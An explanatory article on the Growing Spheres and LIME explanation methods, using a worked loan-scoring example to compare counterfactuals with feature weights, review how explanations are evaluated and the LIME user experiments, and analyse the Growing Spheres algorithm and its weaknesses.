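# Growing Spheres and LIME as decision aids: producing explanations and judging whether they help

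## The case, the model and the explanation

Growing Spheres and LIME are methods for explaining a single prediction of a classifier, a program that assigns a case to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "repay" or "default". Many classifiers combine their inputs in ways that nobody can follow, and people who have to act on a prediction may want to know what it is based on. Growing Spheres searches for a slightly altered version of the case that the classifier would put in a different class. LIME fits a simpler model to the classifier's behaviour on similar cases and reports that model's weights.

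LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, is the older method. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin presented it in *Why Should I Trust You?* at the 2016 KDD data-mining conference as a way to help people judge whether to trust a prediction or a whole model. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, based mainly at the Sorbonne and the insurer AXA, introduced Growing Spheres in December 2017 in *Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning*. They took the underlying problem from earlier work on inverse classification, which looks for the smallest change to a case that changes its predicted class. They published a revised version, *Comparison-based Inverse Classification for Interpretability in Machine Learning*, at a conference in Cádiz in June 2018.

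### The applicant and the model

Suppose a loan officer sees an applicant's details and a classifier's prediction, then decides whether to lend. The officer is the decision-maker, and the applicant, whom the decision affects, is the decision subject. An explanation may suit one and not the other, since the officer wants to know whether to refuse the loan, while the applicant may want to know how to get one next year.

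The bank describes each applicant by three features: income (x₁), debt ratio (x₂) and years in the current job (x₃). A feature is a measurable property of a case. In tabular data, each row is a case and each column is a feature, as Christoph Molnar explains in the *LIME* chapter of his textbook on interpretable machine learning.

The bank also scales the features so that each runs from 0 for the lowest value among its applicants to 1 for the highest. If incomes ran from 20,000 to 120,000 a year, an applicant on 60,000 would have x₁ = 0.40. Scaling matters for any method that measures the distance between two cases. In raw units, a difference of 1 is trivial for income but could be the entire range of the debt ratio, so distances would depend almost entirely on income. Laugel and colleagues assume scaled features. Even after scaling, as Molnar points out, a step of 0.1 in income may not be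 comparable to a step of 0.1 in job tenure.

From the three features the model computes a score:

s = 4x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ − 1.35

The model's class is "approve" if the score s is above 0 and "refuse" otherwise, so there is no need to convert the score into a probability. The applicant on the officer's screen has the values (0.40, 0.55, 0.30).

| | Applicant's value | Weight | Contribution to the score |
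|---|---|---|---|
| Income (x₁) | 0.40 | 4 | 1.60 |
| Debt ratio (x₂) | 0.55 | −3 | −1.65 |
| Years in job (x₃) | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Constant | | | −1.35 |
| Score | | | −1.10 |

The score is well below 0, and the model refuses.

The feature space, which contains all possible applicants, is a cube with sides of length 1. The points where s equals 0 form a plane through the cube. This plane is the decision boundary, where the model's predicted class changes. Applicants in the example are spread evenly through the cube, so about 41% of them are on the approving side. Real applicants would not be spread evenly, since people with long service tend to earn more, and some corners of a real feature space are nearly empty. This affects plausibility, which is whether an altered case describes someone who could really apply.

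A model this simple hardly needs explaining. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (Burkart and Huber, 2020) lists scoring systems, which weight each feature and compare the total with a threshold, among the models that people can interpret directly. Anyone who knows the model can work out by hand what a correct explanation would be, and so notice when a method departs from it. The officer, though, sees only the data and the verdict. For her the model might as well be a neural network, whose decision boundary could be too complex to show as a formula.

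### What the officer would get

With Growing Spheres, the officer would read something like "The model would approve if income were 0.17 higher, the debt ratio 0.13 lower and years in job 0.04 higher." With LIME fitted to the score, she would read a list of weights: income +4, debt ratio −3, years in job +1.

The altered applicant behind the first answer, (0.57, 0.42, 0.34), is a counterfactual, a version of the case that the model puts in a different class. The 2017 paper uses the term "ennemy" for a counterfactual (spelled "enemy" in 2018) and "ally" for a case in the same class as the original. The explanation shown to the officer lists the features that differ between the two applicants and by how much. An explanation with fewer entries is sparser. In one of Laugel and colleagues' examples, a classifier with 58 features predicted that a news article would be unpopular, and the explanation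 had two entries. For the prediction to change to popular, the least-shared article that the article referred to would have needed 2,016 more shares, and the most popular article under each of its keywords would have needed 913 more on average.

People naturally read counterfactuals as advice, but sometimes nobody could follow that advice soon. The lecture slides *Counterfactual Explanations* also start from a refused credit application, in which an unskilled worker asks for 10,000. In their counterfactual, the application would be approved if the worker were more skilled and asked for 8,000.

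LIME's weights come from a local surrogate, a simple model (usually linear) that imitates the classifier around one case. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a doctor whose software predicts flu sees a short list in which sneezing and headache count towards flu and the absence of fatigue counts against it. Such a list is meant to show how the parts of a case relate to the prediction, but it does not include a change that would reverse the prediction. The counterfactual provides such a change without giving the weight of each feature.

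Growing Spheres and LIME are both post-hoc, local and model-agnostic, in the usual terms, which Burkart and Huber define. A post-hoc method explains a finished model, while the alternative, which they call ante-hoc, is to build an understandable model from the start. A local method's explanation holds for one case and its close surroundings, while a global method's explanation covers the whole model. A model-agnostic method works on many or all kinds of classifier.

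In the loan example, a local explanation differs little from a global one, because the weights of a linear score are the same everywhere in the cube. With a curved boundary, weights that hold around this applicant could be wrong for the next one, though an officer may not mind. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, use the reasons for rejecting a particular loan application as their example of local interpretability, and suggest that it suits people who need to justify a specific decision. Someone looking for bias in the model would need global interpretability.

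Being model-agnostic also has drawbacks. For Growing Spheres, Laugel and colleagues assume that users know what the features mean and can run the classifier as often as they like, and they call these assumptions weak. The second seems stronger than they suggest. In their experiments, each round of the search ran the classifier on 10,000 generated cases, and a bank may not let a branch officer do that. A technical team would more likely produce the explanation, and the officer would only read it.

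Both explanations are about the model. Laugel and colleagues state that they want insight into the classifier, whether it is right or wrong, and not into the reality it approximates. Even if the refused applicant would have repaid every instalment, the moves +0.17, −0.13 and +0.04 would be just as correct.

### Is it a good explanation?

This question can mean at least three things for either output, and evidence that answers one may be useless for another.

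Someone who asks whether an explanation is good might be asking whether it matches the model. This property is called fidelity. To check the counterfactual, one puts (0.57, 0.42, 0.34) back into the model and gets a score of 0.01, which is an approval. It is harder to show that no closer applicant would also have been approved. To check the weights, one compares the surrogate's output with the model's on a sample of cases near the applicant. Doshi-Velez and Kim call tests of this kind functionally-grounded evaluation. These tests involve no people and use a formal definition as a proxy for the explanation's quality.

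It is difficult to choose a computational measure to stand in for experiments with people. Doshi-Velez and Kim think such measures are most appropriate once experiments with people have validated them, but also accept them when a method is immature or human experiments would be unethical. Laugel and colleagues, for example, use sparsity to check readability. They count the features each explanation changes, reasoning that people intuitively find short explanations simpler. This is plausible, but they did not test it on readers.

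Or they might mean that a person can predict the model's output from the explanation, which is called simulatability. An officer who has seen LIME's weights and the refusal could be asked what the model will do with a new applicant at (0.55, 0.30, 0.60). The score is 0.55, so the right answer is "approve", whether or not this applicant would repay. Doshi-Velez and Kim call this forward simulation. In their other version, counterfactual simulation, the person sees a case, its prediction and an explanation, and has to say what must change for the model to give a different output. An officer who has read the Growing Spheres answer for one applicant would have to be asked this about another applicant, because otherwise she could repeat what she had read.

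The loan example shows how an explanation can pass the first test and do poorly on the second. The weights +4, −3 and +1 are exactly right, but without the constant or the score the officer knows only the direction of each feature's effect, not how much income is enough. The counterfactual gives her one point just across the boundary, so she has to guess where the rest of the boundary runs. Her success rate would also need a baseline, since always answering "refuse" would be right for about 59% of applicants.

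Doshi-Velez and Kim classify simulation tasks as human-grounded evaluation, in which real people do a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. The participants can be lay people, which makes such studies cheaper and larger than studies of experts. Human-grounded evaluation also includes experiments in which people pick the better of two explanations. These experiments measure preference, and a person may well prefer an explanation that does not help her predict anything.

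The remaining question is whether the explanation helps the officer decide better, which is presumably what the bank cares about. The measure is decision accuracy, or how often her final decision is right, judged by what the borrower actually did rather than by the model's prediction. The most direct test is application-grounded evaluation, in which experts do the real task or a shortened version of it. Doshi-Velez and Kim say that an important baseline is how much explanations written by people help others with the same task. To isolate the effect of the explanation, one would also compare officers who see the prediction and the explanation with officers who see only the prediction. Decision accuracy is harder to measure in lending because the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

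The three kinds of evaluation correspond only partly to the three questions. Doshi-Velez and Kim sort studies by who takes part and how real the task is, while the questions differ in what counts as a correct answer. Volunteers who decide on old loan files with known outcomes provide human-grounded evidence about decisions. Credit officers are experts, but when they try to guess the model's output, their guesses are evidence about simulatability.

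An explanation can also succeed on the second question and fail on the third. Suppose the refused applicant has signed a contract for a much better-paid job that starts next month. The officer has the contract in front of her, but the model has no feature for it. LIME's weights are still exact, and by now she may be able to predict the model's refusals perfectly. If such a tidy explanation persuades her to accept the refusal, and the applicant would have repaid, a faithful and well-understood explanation has contributed to a wrong decision. Following the model's prediction is called reliance, or overreliance when the prediction is wrong.

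Doshi-Velez and Kim write that "the claim of the research should match the type of the evaluation". The flu example in the LIME paper does not follow this rule. Ribeiro and colleagues write that a doctor with an intelligible explanation is clearly much better placed to make a decision. In their experiments, however, non-experts chose between two classifiers and improved a faulty one, which is closer to building models than to diagnosing patients. The survey *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) cites an experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues as a good example of human-grounded evaluation. That seems fair, but the experiments did not test whether explanations help doctors make decisions.

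In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish the correctness of an explanation from the user's understanding, and both of these from how well a person and an AI system perform together. They report that most work in machine learning still relies on computational measures and that user studies are comparatively rare, partly because they take so much time and money.

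## How an explanation is meant to help the person who decides

An explanation does not change the model's prediction. If the loan officer decides better with one, either it has changed which predictions she follows, or someone used explanations to choose or repair the model before she used it. Explanations could improve her decisions in several ways, each of which depends on something the explanation cannot provide, and weights and counterfactuals are not equally useful for each.

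### Rejecting a prediction made for a bad reason

In the flu example, the doctor sees which symptoms led to the prediction and can reject it if the reasons look poor. Ribeiro and colleagues assume that people usually know enough about their field to do this. They mention a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the outcome. A model built on such data could do well in testing and fail on new patients. The problem would be very hard to spot in the raw data, but much easier to spot if the ID number appeared among the reasons for a diagnosis.

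Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, describe two judgements a reader can make. She can judge whether the model should use a feature at all (relevance), such as race when predicting reoffending. She can also judge whether the feature affects the prediction in the right way (mechanism). If more education raised the predicted risk of reoffending, a reader who expects the opposite would suspect an error.

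They also argue formally that the reader needs some such knowledge. Counterfactuals and LIME's weights come from the model alone, so once the officer has seen the prediction, they give her no further information about the true outcome unless she can combine them with something she knows about lending. Otherwise she can do no better than follow the model. They give the example of an alien who sorts texts by topic without understanding human language. The alien could learn that the model associates "basketball" with sport, but it could not notice when the model made a mistake.

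The officer's knowledge might be about lending in general or about this applicant. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) allows for a decision-maker who sees features the model lacks, such as a clinician who can observe the patient directly. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) makes a more basic point: people can check a recommendation only if they know what a solution looks like. Even in a maze, they need to know what counts as a valid path.

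The decision maker's knowledge also has to be correct. Chen and colleagues give "Chicago" as an example of a word that a model should not use to detect fake hotel reviews, but they later explain why it is informative in one dataset. The fake reviews in that dataset were about Chicago hotels, and their writers tended to leave out specific details such as the street. A reader who rejected every prediction that relied on "Chicago" would have rejected some good ones.

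With LIME's weights, the officer can check every feature on the list. Suppose she thinks that years in job should not count, because short contracts are normal in this applicant's industry. The weight of +1 shows that the model does count it, but she still has to work out whether the refusal depends on it. In this case it does not, because even with the most years in job of any applicant (x₃ = 1), the score would rise only from −1.10 to −0.40.

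A counterfactual is less reliable for this purpose because it lists only what changes. Raising income alone to 0.68 would also get the applicant approved, but that explanation would omit debt ratio and years in job, which the model also uses. The officer would find out that the model relied on something absurd only if the counterfactual happened to change it.

### Seeing how close the case is to the boundary

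The officer might also use an explanation to decide how much to defer to the model. If a small change would reverse the refusal, she may treat the application as borderline and look at it more carefully. A counterfactual suits this well because it shows the size of the change. The altered applicant at (0.57, 0.42, 0.34) is about 0.22 from the real one, in a straight line through the cube. The officer can't work out a distance from LIME's weights unless she also has the score.

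It is not obvious whether 0.22 is close. This refusal is fairly typical, since about 46% of refused applicants in the example have scores nearer to 0 than −1.10, but the officer could not tell that from one counterfactual. If the bank's system displays the score, she may not need an explanation for this.

This helps only if the model makes more of its mistakes near the boundary. That is often a reasonable guess, but the counterfactual cannot confirm it. A model that lacks an important feature can be badly wrong about someone far from the boundary.

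*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) uses a bank's counterfactual to show that people's intuitive readings can be invalid when the model's decision boundary is complex. An officer would probably assume that the model also approves anyone slightly better off than the altered applicant, but if the boundary is irregular, the model might reject some of those people.

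### Learning the model's habits

An officer who handles hundreds of applications could learn from the explanations how the model tends to behave. In the loan example she could learn quickly, because the same weights apply to every applicant. She could reconstruct the model almost exactly from the weights and a single counterfactual. The altered applicant is just across the boundary, so the constant must be about −1.36. The true value is −1.35. Without the weights, she could get close with three counterfactuals from different applicants, as long as they were well spread out and not in a line.

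With a curved boundary there is no such shortcut, but *Explanation Navigator* (2026) warns that users may still turn explanations of single cases into unsupported beliefs about the whole model. Participants in its study examined three local explanations and tried to extract several pieces of information from them. When the explanations could not support an answer, participants often made up plausible assumptions to construct one.

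To know when the model is wrong, the officer also needs to see how loans turn out, or to know enough about lending to recognise a faulty pattern in its decisions.

A global explanation may be a better way to teach these habits. Citing only one study, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) conclude in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* that people with more expertise in a field rely less on local explanations, since they can decide from the raw data, and care more about how the model works overall. They also report that users given counterfactuals felt better informed and spent more time considering the recommendation in some studies, while other studies found no such benefit and suggested that counterfactuals only added mental effort.

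### Choosing or repairing the model

Explanations can also help the people who build or buy the model. A developer who sees that the model relies on ID numbers can remove them and retrain it, and the officer then benefits without reading any explanation. This works only if the developer knows the task well enough to recognise a bad feature and the cases she inspects resemble those the model will later be used on.

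Developers often know the task. Chen and colleagues think this is why explanations have been useful for debugging, since someone who already knows the right answers can see where the model goes wrong once they learn what it does.

Weights suit this work because the developer can compare them across many cases. Counterfactuals can reveal faults too. Laugel and colleagues applied Growing Spheres to a classifier that distinguished handwritten 8s from 9s. Many of the pixels it changed were in the bottom left, where closing the loop turns a 9 into an 8. Others were in the top right corner, where the change made little sense, which the researchers took as possible evidence that the classifier had learned an inaccurate boundary. The altered images were not proper digits either. The researchers thought a person would probably still see one of them as a noisy 9, although the classifier now labeled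 it an 8.

### The officer and the applicant

According to Chen and colleagues, loan officers mainly need an explanation to help them understand the true outcomes, while applicants may care more about the model's decision boundary and errors, and would like to know how to appeal.

Suppose the applicant tries to follow the Growing Spheres answer. He pays off enough debt to bring his ratio down to 0.42 and finds a new job at 77,000 a year, which is an income of 0.57. But because the job is new, his value for years in job drops to 0. His new score is −0.33, and the model refuses him again. The explanation was correct, but he could not easily raise his income and his years in job together.

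In *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues note that applicants have little definite information about the outcome when their application does not exactly match a single-point counterfactual. They suggest giving ranges of values instead, and tested this with 252 people playing loan applicants.

The same answer is not much use to the officer. She cannot raise the applicant's income, and knowing that the model would approve a richer person with less debt gives her no reason to think its decision about this applicant is wrong. A list of weights might help her more. If it showed that an old bankruptcy counted heavily against him, she could ask what had caused it and decide whether it still mattered, even though the applicant could do nothing to change it.

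He might still contest the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) accepts that counterfactuals can sometimes provide evidence for a challenge, but argues that people need background knowledge about the kind of evidence they are looking for. Even applicants who know their own circumstances well may not know which explanations to ask for.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union said a national court could find it a sufficient explanation to tell a person how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. The Court linked the right to an explanation to her right to contest a fully automated decision, so the ruling is about the people subject to decisions, not about helping officers decide.

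Some decision-makers want to know what to change. Laugel and colleagues give the example of a business analyst whose model predicts whether a customer will buy something. The analyst would want an explanation based on features he can influence, and they suggest restricting Growing Spheres to such features in future work. The loan officer's situation is different because her job is to judge the applicant as he is.

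### What LIME's experiments tested

Ribeiro and colleagues ran three experiments in which people judged or improved a whole model. The experiments used text and images, not tables.

In one experiment, researchers recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, who had a basic knowledge of religion but were not machine-learning experts. The workers compared two classifiers that labelled texts as being about Christianity or atheism. Both had learned from newsgroup posts, but the researchers had cleaned one classifier's data by removing many features that would not carry over to other texts. A classifier trained on the uncleaned posts relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have no connection to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

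| Training data | Accuracy on the original test set | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone relying on the original test set would therefore pick the worse classifier. Each worker saw six documents with explanations for both classifiers side by side, each explanation containing up to six words. The worker then chose which classifier would perform better in the real world.

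The researchers compared LIME with a greedy method, which removes the most influential words one by one until the prediction changes. They picked the documents either at random or with submodular pick, an algorithm that chooses documents whose explanations cover the important words without much repetition. They tested each of the four combinations with 100 workers. Workers were good at finding the better classifier in all four, but they did better with LIME than with the greedy method, and better with submodular pick than with random documents.

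The greedy method is the closest in the paper to a counterfactual explanation because it also looks for a change that alters the prediction. LIME did better than the greedy method, but that is weak evidence about how LIME compares with Growing Spheres, which searches differently and was designed for numerical features.

Every worker saw some kind of explanation, so the experiment does not measure how much better they did than people who saw only the documents and predictions. Ribeiro and colleagues cite earlier work in which people looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on the newsgroup data and still missed its serious problems. This makes it more likely that the explanations helped, but a comparison group without explanations would have been a much better test.

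In another experiment, Mechanical Turk workers tried to improve the worse classifier by marking words for removal. Ten workers each looked at ten documents, with ten words per explanation, and the researchers retrained the classifier separately for each worker. Five new workers then worked on each of those ten classifiers, which produced 50 classifiers, and a final round produced 250. Each round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers did not know those pages existed. With submodular pick, workers removed an average of 200 words along each path, and at least half of the workers had chosen 174 of these.

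This is fairly good evidence that non-experts can use LIME to repair a text classifier. The comparison was again between ways of picking documents, so it does not show how well people would have done with a plain list of the model's most important words. The task was also favourable, because most people can see that "Host" has little to do with atheism. The features in a lending model would be harder to judge, since income, debt ratio and years in job all look like sensible things for a lender to consider.

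The best-known of the three experiments used a deliberately bad image classifier. The researchers trained it on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, so it learned to predict "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the image. They then showed ten of its predictions, without explanations, to 27 graduate students who had all taken a graduate course in machine learning. Eight of the predictions were correct, and the two mistakes were a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same ten images with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions.

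Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 participants trusted the classifier, and afterwards 3 did. The number who mentioned snow or the background as something the classifier might be using rose from 12 to 25.

The rise to 25 is large, and the explanations probably caused most of it. But there was no control group that looked twice without explanations, and some students may have reconsidered because they saw the same pictures and heard the same questions again. The test also did not include a good classifier. The drop in trust was right in this case, but the result does not show whether explanations would also have made people distrust a model that deserved their trust.

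The paper's only test of trust in single predictions used simulated users. Ribeiro and colleagues took classifiers of book and DVD reviews, marked a random quarter of the features as untrustworthy, and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if removing those features from the review changed it. The simulated user knew which features were untrustworthy. It removed those that appeared in LIME's explanation from the local surrogate and mistrusted the prediction if the surrogate's output changed. LIME did better than the three methods they compared it with, on both sets of reviews and for all four classifiers.

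This simulation assumes knowledge the officer may lack. Its standard of trustworthiness also depends on the model's behaviour, not the true label, so a wrong prediction could count as trustworthy. This makes the simulation closer to a test of fidelity than of decision accuracy.

Another simulation tested whether explanations help a user choose between two models. The researchers added ten artificial features that were linked to the class in the training and validation data but not in the test data. They trained pairs of random forests whose validation accuracy was within 0.1% of each other and whose test accuracy differed by at least 5%. The simulated user marked any artificial features that appeared in the explanations and chose the model with fewer predictions that depended on them. Over 800 runs, the simulated user chose correctly more often with LIME than with the greedy method. Submodular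 pick helped most when the user saw only a few explanations. The result supports using LIME to choose between models, but only for someone who recognises every bad feature that appears in an explanation.

### The case for learning from examples

Laugel and colleagues justify Growing Spheres differently, citing research on teaching to argue that people learn well from examples. In one study, by Watson and Shipman, generated examples helped students "see" abstract concepts they had struggled to understand from more formal explanations. They also cite work on real-life examples in statistics teaching and on worked examples for novices.

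They also argue that an explanation should represent the classifier accurately and be easy to read, but that these aims can conflict when the classifier is complex, and forcing its behaviour into an unsuitable form may mislead people. They point to an earlier method that explained predictions by the direction in which the model's output changed fastest. For some cases at the edge of the training data, that direction pointed away from the decision boundary. Using a nearby case in the other class as the explanation avoids this problem, because anyone can run that case through the classifier and confirm its class.

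The accuracy argument seems sound, but the teaching research is a weak basis for expecting better decisions. The title of Watson and Shipman's study refers to "learner generated examples", which suggests that the students made the examples themselves. An officer who reads an algorithm's output does not get that practice. A teacher's examples also illustrate a concept that students ought to learn, whereas Growing Spheres illustrates the model's decision rule, including its mistakes. Laugel and colleagues accept that some of the generated cases may be absurd. They ran no user test and leave validation with industry experts to future work.

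Evidence about other kinds of example is also hard to apply to Growing Spheres. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 26 participants to think aloud as they made decisions with a model's help. Some overrode a prediction because they had a strong view of the outcome, others because the explanation revealed a feature they thought wrong or because they had reason to think the model unreliable. Examples helped more than feature weights, but these were similar, real cases from the training data, shown with their true labels. Participants could therefore see if the model had misclassified a similar person. The applicant that Growing Spheres generates never took out a loan, so the officer has no repayment record to compare with the model's prediction.

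## Producing a counterfactual with Growing Spheres

Laugel and colleagues state the task of Growing Spheres as a minimisation problem. They call the original case x, the altered case e and the classifier f, and give the move from x to e a cost:

c(x, e) = ‖x − e‖₂ + γ‖x − e‖₀

The aim is to find the e with the lowest cost among all the cases for which f(e) differs from f(x).

The first term is the straight-line distance between the two cases, which is the square root of the sum of the squared feature changes. The second term is the number of features that changed, multiplied by a weight γ (gamma). The altered applicant at (0.57, 0.42, 0.34) is about 0.218 from the real one and differs in three features, so with γ = 1 the total is 3.218. At that weight, the second term adds 1 for each changed feature, however small the change, which equals the distance from moving a single feature across its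 whole range.

This problem is hard to solve exactly. The function being minimized jumps as soon as a feature changes, however slightly, and when a classifier returns only a class, its output doesn't show which direction leads to the boundary. Laugel and colleagues therefore handle the two terms one at a time. They first look for a nearby counterfactual, however many features it changes, and then undo as many of those changes as they can. They describe this as a heuristic that approximates the solution.

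### The two steps

In the first step, the algorithm generates n random points in a ball of radius η (eta) around the case and runs the classifier on each. If any of them is a counterfactual, there may be a closer one that the sample missed, so the algorithm halves η and samples again. It repeats this until a sample contains no counterfactuals.

It then searches outwards, sampling n points in the layer between η and 2η from the case, then in the layer between 2η and 3η, and so on until a layer contains at least one counterfactual. It keeps the one closest to the case.

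To generate a point, the algorithm picks a random direction and then a random distance between the inner and outer edges of the layer. This does not spread the points quite uniformly over the layer, although Laugel and colleagues write that it does. The outer part of a layer has more volume than the inner part but receives no more points. In a three-dimensional ball, for example, half the points land within half the radius, which contains only an eighth of the volume. This does no harm, since nearby points are the ones that matter.

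The second step shortens the explanation. The algorithm resets the feature with the smallest change to its original value and runs the classifier again. If the case is still a counterfactual, the algorithm goes on to the next smallest change. As soon as a reset returns the case to its original class, the algorithm undoes that reset and stops. It starts with the smallest changes because they are probably the least relevant to the nearby boundary. Laugel and colleagues call this a naive heuristic too.

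### The refused applicant

The applicant at (0.40, 0.55, 0.30) has a score of −1.10. Because the model is linear, his exact distance from the boundary is 1.10 divided by the length of the weight vector, or 1.10 / √(4² + 3² + 1²) = 1.10 / √26 ≈ 0.216.

With η = 0.1, the first ball contains no approvals, so there is no need to halve it. The layer from 0.1 to 0.2 contains none either. The layer from 0.2 to 0.3 crosses the boundary, and about 7% of the random points in it would be approvals. Suppose the bank's technical team draws a few hundred points there and the closest approval makes the changes shown in the first row of this table.

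| | Income | Debt ratio | Years in job | Score | Class | Cost at γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest approval found | +0.19 | −0.13 | +0.03 | 0.08 | approve | 3.232 |
| After resetting years in job | +0.19 | −0.13 | 0 | 0.05 | approve | 2.230 |
| After resetting debt ratio | +0.19 | 0 | 0 | −0.34 | refuse | |

The last reset fails, so the algorithm returns the second row. The officer would read that the model would approve an applicant with an income of 79,000 instead of 60,000 and a debt ratio of 0.42 instead of 0.55.

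That counterfactual is correct, but raising income alone by 0.276 also gives an approval, with a score of 0.004, and has a lower cost of 1.276. The second step could not have found this answer because it only removes changes. It cannot increase the income change to compensate for leaving the debt ratio alone.

The result also depends on chance. Another run might find the changes +0.16, −0.15 and +0.05, with a score of 0.04. This applicant is closer to the real one (0.225 away instead of 0.232), but resetting years in job brings the score down to −0.01, so the algorithm stops at once and the explanation has three entries. The closer the first step gets to the boundary, the less room the second step has to reset anything. With 10,000 points in the layer, the closest approval would typically be about 0.218 away, with a score of at most 0.01 or so, and the officer would nearly always get all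 three changes, as in the answer she read at the start (+0.17, −0.13 and +0.04).

### Choosing η, n and γ

With the settings Laugel and colleagues used in their experiments, η = 0.001 and n = 10,000, finding the refused applicant's counterfactual would take about 217 rounds and more than two million calls to the model. With η = 0.1 and the same n, it would take three rounds and 30,000 calls, and the counterfactual would be only about 0.002 further away. A very small η seems wasteful here, although it protects against missing the nearest boundary when its distance is unknown.

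A large η is not much of a problem, because the halving corrects it. The number of points, n, determines how thorough each round is. Even when a sample contains no counterfactuals, the ball may still contain some, and the algorithm can easily miss a small pocket of approvals close to the applicant.

The remaining setting, γ, has no effect on the explanations because it appears in the cost function but in neither step of the algorithm. Laugel and colleagues report setting it to 1.

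If the algorithm did minimise distance plus γ times the number of features changed, γ would matter a good deal. The nearest approval for the refused applicant is 0.275 away if only one feature may change, 0.220 if two may and 0.216 if all three may. Changing one feature gives the lowest total when γ is above about 0.055, and changing all three does so only when γ is below about 0.004.

Someone who wants γ to affect the choice of counterfactual could run the search many times and keep the result with the lowest objective value. Trying each feature alone first would also be sensible, since it takes few calls to the model. For this applicant, it would show that raising income by just over 0.275 or lowering the debt ratio by 0.367 is enough to change the decision, but that no number of years in the job would be.

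In 2018, Laugel and colleagues described the effect of the settings as something they were still studying.

### A layer that the first version skips

The algorithm as printed in 2017 contains a mistake. After the halving, it sets the layer's edges to η and 2η, but it moves both edges outwards before it samples. It therefore skips the layer from η to 2η and starts with the one from 2η to 3η. The 2018 version fixes this by sampling before it moves the edges.

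With η = 0.1 the mistake makes no difference to the refused applicant, since nobody within 0.2 of him would be approved. With η = 0.4, however, the first ball contains approvals, so the algorithm halves η to 0.2 and finds none in the smaller ball. The 2017 version then skips the layer from 0.2 to 0.4 and starts at 0.4, almost twice as far away as the boundary. The same problem occurs whenever the algorithm has halved η, because the layer it skips is part of the ball in which it has just found counterfactuals. In Laugel and colleagues' experiments η was so small that halving was probably rare. Anyone who implements the method should work from the later version.

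### Too many directions

With many features, few random directions lead to the boundary by a route close to the shortest. *On the computation of counterfactual explanations* (2019), a survey of search methods, gives this as the main weakness of Growing Spheres, which has to sample the whole input space around a case. The survey does not quantify the problem, so the estimates below are an original calculation that assumes a flat boundary.

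Let h be the distance to the boundary. A point in a direction at an angle θ to the shortest route must be at least h / cos θ away to be on the other side. In three dimensions, a few of 10,000 random directions will point almost straight at the boundary, so the nearest counterfactual in the sample will be little more than h away. In 58 dimensions, the number of features in Laugel and colleagues' news data, cos θ for a random direction averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 1/√58, or about 0.13. Only one direction in 10,000 has a cosine above 0.47, so we would not expect a single batch of 10,000 points to include a counterfactual until the points were about 2.1h away.

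The full search does slightly better than this because it samples 10,000 new directions in every layer. If the boundary is h = 0.2 away and η = 0.001, the first counterfactual typically appears at about 1.85h, or 0.37, after about 3.7 million calls to the classifier. The case has then moved h towards the boundary and about 1.56h sideways, so most of the change is irrelevant to the class. For a small image with 784 pixels, the first counterfactual would be five to six times as far away as the boundary.

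The second step removes some of this sideways movement, since every reset shortens the distance. But it removes changes from smallest to largest, regardless of whether they matter, and stops at the first failure.

Suppose the bank's data included a fourth feature that the model ignores, such as the day of the month of the application. The first step might find an approval with changes of +0.19, −0.13 and +0.03 in the usual features and +0.15 in the day. The algorithm would reset years in job, fail to reset the debt ratio and stop. The officer would read that the model would approve this man if he earned more, owed less and had applied four or five days later. She might well reject the prediction because relying on the date is absurd, although the model ignores the date. To avoid this, the algorithm could try every remaining feature after a failed reset, which takes only one more call to the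 model for each.

### Scales, categories and features that cannot change

Laugel and colleagues assume that all features have the same scale, but the choice of scale partly determines which counterfactual is found. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell showed this with a neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, their entrance exam score and their race. For each student, they looked for the change that would give an average prediction.

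One student had a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48. When Wachter and colleagues measured distance in raw units, the counterfactual had a grade average of −1.6 and an exam score of 45.9. Exam scores cover a much wider range than grade averages, so even a large change in the grade average added little distance. When they divided each change by how much that feature usually varies, the counterfactual for the same network kept the grade average at 3.7 and lowered the exam score to 32.4.

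Categorical features are harder to handle than numeric ones. In the law school data, race was coded as 0 or 1, but the search produced values such as 0.3 and −1.0. Limiting the feature to the range from 0 to 1 would still have allowed 0.3, so Wachter and colleagues ran the search once with race fixed at 0 and once with it fixed at 1, and kept the closer counterfactual. The same approach would work for Growing Spheres if there are only a few categories, but each additional categorical feature multiplies the number of runs.

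*CARLA* (Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues, 2021), a software library for comparing counterfactual methods, takes a different approach. Its version of Growing Spheres picks the value of each yes-or-no feature at random and uses spheres only for the numerical features. The random values are always valid, but the method can change a yes-or-no feature unnecessarily, and switching someone from tenant to homeowner is a large change.

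In another comparison, *Causality-based Counterfactual Explanation for Classification Models* (Duong, Li and Xu, 2021), Growing Spheres handled categorical features poorly. On census data with six such features, it left an average of between 1.7 and 3.5 unchanged, fewer than any other method. Duong, Li and Xu had converted the categories to arbitrary numbers, which does not suit a method based on distance, so a better encoding might have helped.

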